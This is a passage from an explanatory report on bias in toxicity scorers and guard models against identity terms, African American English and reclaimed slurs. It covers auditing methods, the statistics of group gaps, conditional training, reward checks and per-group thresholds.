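Guard models still treat groups differently. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl that at least one data filter had already flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, counting its "controversial" label as a flag. Some of the sentences were harmful, so these are not false positive rates. But two annotators who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of those the guard models flagged.

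Repairs for reclaimed slurs are at an earlier stage. Adding a definition of reclamation to ShieldGemma's policy mostly made the model more lenient. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), an entry in a competition to detect reclaimed slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets, reports that training is difficult because labelled tweets are scarce, few of them contain reclaimed uses, and the ways people reclaim slurs differ between languages.

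### Why a gain on one test may not carry over

Template sentences contain little besides the identity term, so removing that term's effect can be enough to correct their scores. Real posts often contain other words that raise the score. Suppose a scorer adds up a value for each feature of a text and converts the total *t* to a score with 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ). Every text starts at −2, and "gay" adds 2. "I am a gay man" then scores 0.50, and a repair that removes the effect of "gay" lowers it to 0.12. If a real post also contains a friendly swear word worth 2 and a mention of violence worth 1, it scores 0.95 before the repair and 0.73 after it, so a scorer with a threshold of 0.7 still flags it.

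The harmless text used to repair a scorer may also differ from what people in the group write. Wikipedia articles can teach the scorer that "gay" appears in neutral prose, but they contain few jokes between friends.

Dialect bias is harder to repair than bias against identity terms, because dialect runs through a whole text, whereas identity terms can be listed and swapped one word at a time. The toxicity labels for African American English (AAE) are also more doubtful. If raters labelled a friendly AAE tweet toxic, adding harmless mentions of "gay" to the training data does not correct that label.

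In Zhou and colleagues' tests, training on the hardest third of the examples cut false positives on tweets with ordinary identity terms from 10.2% to 6.3%, but the ratio between Black and white authors rose. Debiased training aimed at swear words cut false positives on tweets with swear words from 64.7% to 43.7%, but raised them to 14.0% on tweets with identity terms and lowered F1 from 92.3 to 85.6. Their data can't show whether any method helps with reclaimed slurs, because the test set seems to have had only 14 harmless tweets with slurs or similar terms, judging by the false positive rates.

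The table lists the repairs with the clearest measurements. The gains come from different tests and can't be ranked against one another.

| Repair | Bias addressed | Measured gain | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless examples added (Dixon and colleagues) | Identity terms | Differences in false positive rate down 29% on templates | AUC 0.960 to 0.959 |
| Terms swapped, Dutch (Bauer and colleagues) | Identity terms | Acceptable posts misclassified: 28% to 16–19% | Offensive posts not recognised: 9% to about 20% |
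| Strong penalty on terms (Kennedy and colleagues) | Identity terms | News articles wrongly flagged: 22.2% to 9.9% | Precision on Gab 69.9% to 64.3%; no more hate missed |
| Small correcting model (Sturman and colleagues) | Identity terms | Variance of hate scores across groups down 66% | Precision–recall measure down 1.8% |
| Dialect hidden (Xia and colleagues) | AAE | False positives 20.9% to 17.7%; no gain on a second dataset | Accuracy 81.2% to 80.3% |
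| Tweets relabelled (Zhou and colleagues) | AAE | False positives 16.8% to 12.7% | F1 92.3 to 91.6 |
| Equal shares of each dialect (Kim and colleagues) | Five English dialects | Average difference in false positive rate: 11.5 points to 0 | None found, on an easy test |

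## How can a team use a scorer without passing on its bias?

A team that can't retrain its scorer can still measure the scorer's errors and limit their effect on a language model. Researchers have tested two ways to limit the effect: tagging toxic text instead of deleting it, and setting a separate threshold for each group. The other practices are mostly recommendations based on past failures, and the studies behind them don't measure how much bias these practices keep out of a finished model.

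### Auditing the scorer

An audit needs only the scorer's outputs, so it works on closed services, as Hartmann and colleagues showed with five commercial ones. The team first settles on the scorer version and threshold it will use in practice. It then collects harmless and harmful texts for each group, and counts the harmless ones the scorer flags and the harmful ones it misses.

The texts should resemble what the scorer will process, such as web pages for a filter or model outputs for a judge. The team also has to know which group each text belongs to. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, favors dialect labels from people over those from a classifier. A team can also use text by authors who have stated their race. Zhou and colleagues used such tweets from 4,132 people, 374 of them African American, but a team would still have to label the tweets for harm. For reclaimed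 slurs, a team can start with the 109 templates by Dorn and colleagues.

Here is an invented audit of African American English (AAE) and White-aligned English (WAE), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | AAE | WAE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts | 400 | 400 |
| Flagged by mistake | 60, or 15% (11.8–18.8%) | 32, or 8% (5.7–11.1%) |
| Harmful texts | 200 | 200 |
| Missed | 50, or 25% (19.5–31.4%) | 44, or 22% (16.8–28.2%) |

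If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two false positive rates and *n₁* and *n₂* the numbers of harmless texts, an approximate 95% interval for the gap is

*p₁* − *p₂* ± 1.96 × √[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂*]

This gives a gap of 7 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 11.4, so the scorer very probably over-flags AAE. With the same rates but only 100 harmless texts per group, the interval would be −1.8 to 15.8, too wide to show whether the scorer over-flags AAE. The 3-point gap in misses has an interval from −5.3 to 11.3, so it could easily be due to chance.

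These figures depend on accurate labels, so people who know the dialect should read a sample of the flagged texts, including those labelled harmful. If they judged 30 of the 150 flagged AAE texts labelled harmful to be harmless, the false positives would rise to 90 out of 430 harmless texts, or 21%. The WAE texts need the same check, because correcting only one group's labels would distort the gap. The reviewers should also read some unflagged texts, because wrong labels there affect the rates too.

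A gap between groups can also come from the choice of test texts. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on 421 *HateCheck* templates, each filled in for seven groups. For each template, they subtracted the other six groups' average error from each group's error. Most of the apparent gaps in false positives disappeared, because they had come from *HateCheck* including reclaimed slurs for only some groups. An audit therefore needs matched sentences to compare groups fairly, and a separate test of the language each community uses.

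Every model had a balanced accuracy above 0.95, but the matched sentences also showed that two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. Adding a definition of hate speech that names sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

Teams can also overlook a group. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2023) warn that methods for finding bias are often ad hoc and depend on the judgement of whoever runs them. They propose a keyword-based method that they developed for Twitter's abuse models.

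### How large a gap appears by chance?

When a group is small, a few texts can produce a large gap between it and other groups. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, audited a classifier of TikTok videos and found an 8-point gap in false positive rates. The rates came from 2 errors in 12 harmless clips whose language the software couldn't identify and 4 errors in 46 harmless English clips. The difference was not statistically significant, and one more or one fewer error in the smaller group would change its rate by 8.3 points, more than the whole gap.

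They found firmer evidence by checking how much text reached the classifier. It read only the first 64 word pieces of each clip's text, which cut off more of the Vietnamese clips than the English ones. This evidence is firmer because it draws on every clip, while only harmless clips can show false positives. A team can check its own pipeline for such limits before scoring anything.

Comparing more groups widens the gap that chance alone produces between the best and worst results. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a scorer with an error rate of exactly 10% for every group. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the groups that appeared best and worst served.

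| Groups compared | 100 texts per group | 200 texts | 400 texts | 800 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

If the true rate is 10% for every group, a rate measured on 100 texts will typically be off by about 3 points. Among ten groups, one will probably measure well above 10% and another well below it, so some group will always rank last, even if the scorer treats them all alike.

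The bootstrap, the usual way to put an interval around such a gap, recalculates the gap on many random resamples of the data. It fails here because the gap is the highest rate minus the lowest, which can't be negative. In the simulations, the bootstrap interval never included a true gap of zero, and it included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time instead of 95%.

Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test to check whether a gap between groups is larger than chance alone would produce. The team randomly shuffles the results among the groups, keeping each group's size, and recalculates the gap thousands of times. In the researchers' own data, the larger Qwen3Guard's false positive rates differed by 11.2 points between the best and worst languages, but the average gap after shuffling was 11.6 points, so chance could explain the difference. For missed hate, the gap was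 68.6 points, far above the shuffled average of 23.5.

An audit needs more texts to detect smaller differences between groups. By one calculation, if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 texts per group give an 80% chance of detecting a group whose rate is 10 percentage points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. Harmless and harmful texts each need a sample of this size, so an audit of ten groups would need 4,000 texts to detect the larger difference and 16,000 to detect the smaller.

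Texts made from the same template aren't independent. In *HateCheck*'s test of implicit hate, each language had about 140 sentences but only about 20 templates, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent sentences. Filling Dorn and colleagues' 109 templates with eight slurs each therefore adds much less evidence than the same number of independent posts would.

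### Tagging text instead of deleting it

Before deleting anything, a team can run its filter on a sample, compare removal rates between groups and have people read what the filter would remove. Reading 200 randomly chosen flagged pages per group is enough to estimate the share that is harmless to within about 7 percentage points. Dodge and colleagues ran this kind of check on C4 only after its release, when the word list had already removed a far larger share of pages labelled African American English than of pages labelled White-aligned English. A team that keeps the removed text can restore it later.

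The team could also keep toxic text in the training data and mark it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, call this conditional training. They split each document into sentences, scored each sentence with Detoxify and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it depending on its score. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence along with their markers. To generate new text, they prompted the model with the "good" marker.

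The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of their text was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth as high. Filtering also reduced toxicity a lot, but the model trained on filtered text was less accurate at predicting the last word of a passage. The conditionally trained model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, though its text was somewhat less varied. Conditional training worked best when used from the start. Models that switched to it after half or nine-tenths of their training stayed more toxic.

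Conditional training lets the model learn from mislabelled text, but it doesn't remove the scorer's bias from what the model writes. For example, a collection might have 1,000 harmless sentences in AAE and 99,000 in WAE, and the scorer might wrongly mark 400 of the first and 5,000 of the second as "bad". AAE then makes up 600 of the 94,600 "good" sentences, or 0.63% instead of 1%. A model that learned the data perfectly would write AAE at that lower rate after a "good" marker, just as it would if the team had deleted the "bad" sentences. With conditional training, though, it would also have learned from the 400 mislabelled AAE sentences.

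Korbak and colleagues' main tests don't measure how well the models handle AAE, so they leave this benefit untested. Detoxify also supplied both the markers and the final toxicity scores, so some of the improvement may come from the models avoiding harmless text that Detoxify scores as toxic.

Developers have used the idea in larger systems. According to Arnett and colleagues, Google used a fixed version of Perspective to add such markers to part of the training data for PaLM 2, a 2023 language model. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning tag throughout unsafe text, then steers the model away from sentences likely to produce the tag.

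A team can also tag documents without a toxicity scorer. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labels training documents with the address of the website they came from. Prompting the trained model with Wikipedia's address lowered the Detoxify scores of its text. This method keeps a scorer's mistakes out of the labels, but a model imitating Wikipedia is also unlikely to write much AAE.

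*Deep Ignorance* (2025) offers a reason to delete some dangerous material from training data but not toxic text. Removing text related to biological threats protected models in a way that later tampering did not easily undo, whereas filtering for toxicity doesn't seem to give lasting protection. The paper speculates that this is because helping to build a weapon requires precise knowledge and being rude does not.

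### Checking a reward before and after training

A scorer used as a reward can pass on its bias even if it never flags anything, so the team should compare its raw scores on pairs of texts that have the same meaning and sound equally natural.

If a scorer penalizes AAE replies by *δ*, reward training multiplies their odds by exp(−*δ*/*β*), where *β* controls how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model. To keep the odds from falling by more than 10%, *δ* must be no larger than about 0.105 × *β*. When *β* is 0.1, this limit is about 0.01, a twentieth of the gap between Perspective's scores for "I can't forget you" and "Cant fuhgit you". If the score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.1, measuring their average to within 0.01 takes about 400 pairs.

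A team that finds a larger gap can give the toxicity score less weight in the reward. This has the same effect on the odds as raising *β*, so it reduces the bias against the dialect but also weakens the pressure against real toxicity. If the reward depends on a yes-or-no flag, the team can instead count how often the decision changes between the two versions. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) uses this "flip rate" to compare messages in plain English with versions that mix in another language.

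After training, the team can give the old and new models the same prompts in both dialects and with different identity terms. It should compare the models' refusals. It should also have people check whether the replies stay on topic and whether the model preserves AAE when it edits someone's writing, because a toxicity score can't detect these problems.

Chehbouni and colleagues came closest to testing whether such checks help. They removed training examples that named certain groups, and refusals of prompts about those groups fell. Because they worked with preference data, it is uncertain how well the approach would correct a toxicity reward.

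### Using a different judge, and people

A team should not evaluate a model with the same scorer that filtered its training data or supplied its reward. The two scorers should also be trained on different data. Detoxify, for example, is a poor check on a model trained with Perspective because the two scorers' training data overlaps.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels for new evaluations where possible, either alone or alongside calibrated classifiers with public parameters. Researchers who use a language model as a judge should publish its settings and instructions.

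Human ratings are most valuable when toxic outputs are rare, and reading the flagged texts then takes little time. Suppose a model writes 10,000 texts, of which 20 are toxic, and the scorer flags 80% of the toxic texts and 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 116 texts, only 16 of them correctly. A few people could read all 116 in a day and remove the false positives from the result.

Finding what the judge missed is much harder. If people read 300 randomly chosen unflagged texts and find nothing toxic, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged texts are toxic. That limit is five times the model's true rate of 0.2%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,000 texts and still find nothing toxic.

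### Separate thresholds for each group

If a scorer rates one group's texts too high by a constant amount, a higher threshold for that group corrects the error. In the earlier example of eight comments, no single threshold separates the toxic comments from the harmless ones, but thresholds of 0.8 for comments that mention "gay" and 0.5 for the others do.

Setting a separate threshold for each identity group doesn't always correct a real scorer's bias. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a classifier on Civil Comments and chose each group's threshold to bring its error rate close to that of comments mentioning no identity. The gap between the two error rates only fell from 19.9 points to 19.7 for comments mentioning white people. It rose from 9.3 to 11.2 for those mentioning Muslims, although that rise amounts to about five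 errors in 247 test comments.

The result was poor for comments mentioning white people because the classifier ranked them badly. It scored a toxic one above a harmless one only 76% of the time, so moving the threshold mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers didn't solve the problem either. When the classifier decided only the 70% of comments it was most confident about, its overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%, but the gap for comments mentioning white people was still 11.4 points.

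Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, had more success with a method that adjusts the scores before applying a threshold. They measured the gaps in detection rate and false positive rate between comments that mention a topic and those that don't, and reported the larger of the two. For religion, the adjustment reduced this gap from 18 points to 8, but for comments mentioning LGBT people it stayed at 15. Adjustments like this can also stop working if the threshold changes later. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) notes that its own method must then be rerun.

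Separate thresholds may be most practical for languages, which software can usually identify without learning anything sensitive about the author. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) tested them on news topics in African languages. When all languages shared one threshold, 79.5% of the automatic labels for Somali articles were correct, compared with 94.4% when Somali had its own.

They need plenty of labelled text, though. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fitted thresholds for 51 languages on user requests, aiming for an error rate of at most 5%. On new requests, the error rate exceeded 5% about half the time. A threshold that only just meets a target on one sample will often miss it on another. Neither study involved toxicity.

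For dialect, the team would have to know who writes in AAE, and a dialect label can act as a proxy for race. If a website stored such labels or guessed its users' sexuality, the records could harm those users if they leaked. Wrong guesses would also lead the team to apply the wrong threshold. Subasi and Chudziak declined to infer demographic groups in their audit because the inferred labels could be biased.

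Treating groups equally can also be unfair to individuals, since two people could post the same sentence and only one of them would have it removed. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) examines this conflict. One method that Baldini and colleagues tested changes some decisions at random to equalise the groups' error rates.

However, a single threshold doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proves that even when scores are calibrated for every group, sometimes no useful single threshold makes flags equally reliable across groups. Which inequality matters more depends on the use. The objection about individuals is strong when a website removes posts, but weaker when a team filters training data, because filtering doesn't remove anyone's post from public view. In both uses, a higher threshold for text that mentions a group will also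 let through more abuse of that group.

### What should replace Perspective?

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor to Perspective. Seven of them bear directly on bias.

| Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Accept information about the speaker, the target and the conversation, and report when it is missing | The same words can be friendly or abusive |
| Make the score reflect how far people agree | A single label hides disputes |
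| Define toxicity with affected communities and record their disagreements | One group's view can become the standard |
| Publish the model, its training data and the labelling instructions | Outsiders can't trace the cause of a bias |
| Test and report every language separately | An average hides poorly served languages |
| Keep the tool separate from the systems it evaluates | A model can learn its judge's mistakes |
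| Have independent auditors test it continuously, and publish the findings and fixes | Known biases can persist |

Nobody has yet built and tested a scorer that meets all ten requirements, and some of them conflict with privacy. Information about speakers would help a scorer recognise reclaimed slurs, and information about raters would help outsiders trace bias, but both mean holding more personal data about vulnerable people. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this conflict without resolving it. They also found no classifier with both citable versions and a clear statement of what it measures.

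Hartmann and colleagues' archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets lets teams compare a new scorer with Perspective on the same texts and find groups for which the two disagree. To protect the people who wrote the texts, the archive contains only record identifiers and scores, so users have to retrieve the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available. Hartmann and colleagues advise using the archive only for historical comparison, since treating its scores as correct labels would pass Perspective's errors on to whatever replaces it. They also urge teams with benchmarks that Perspective hasn't scored to score them and save the results before 31 December 2026, along with the date and threshold used.
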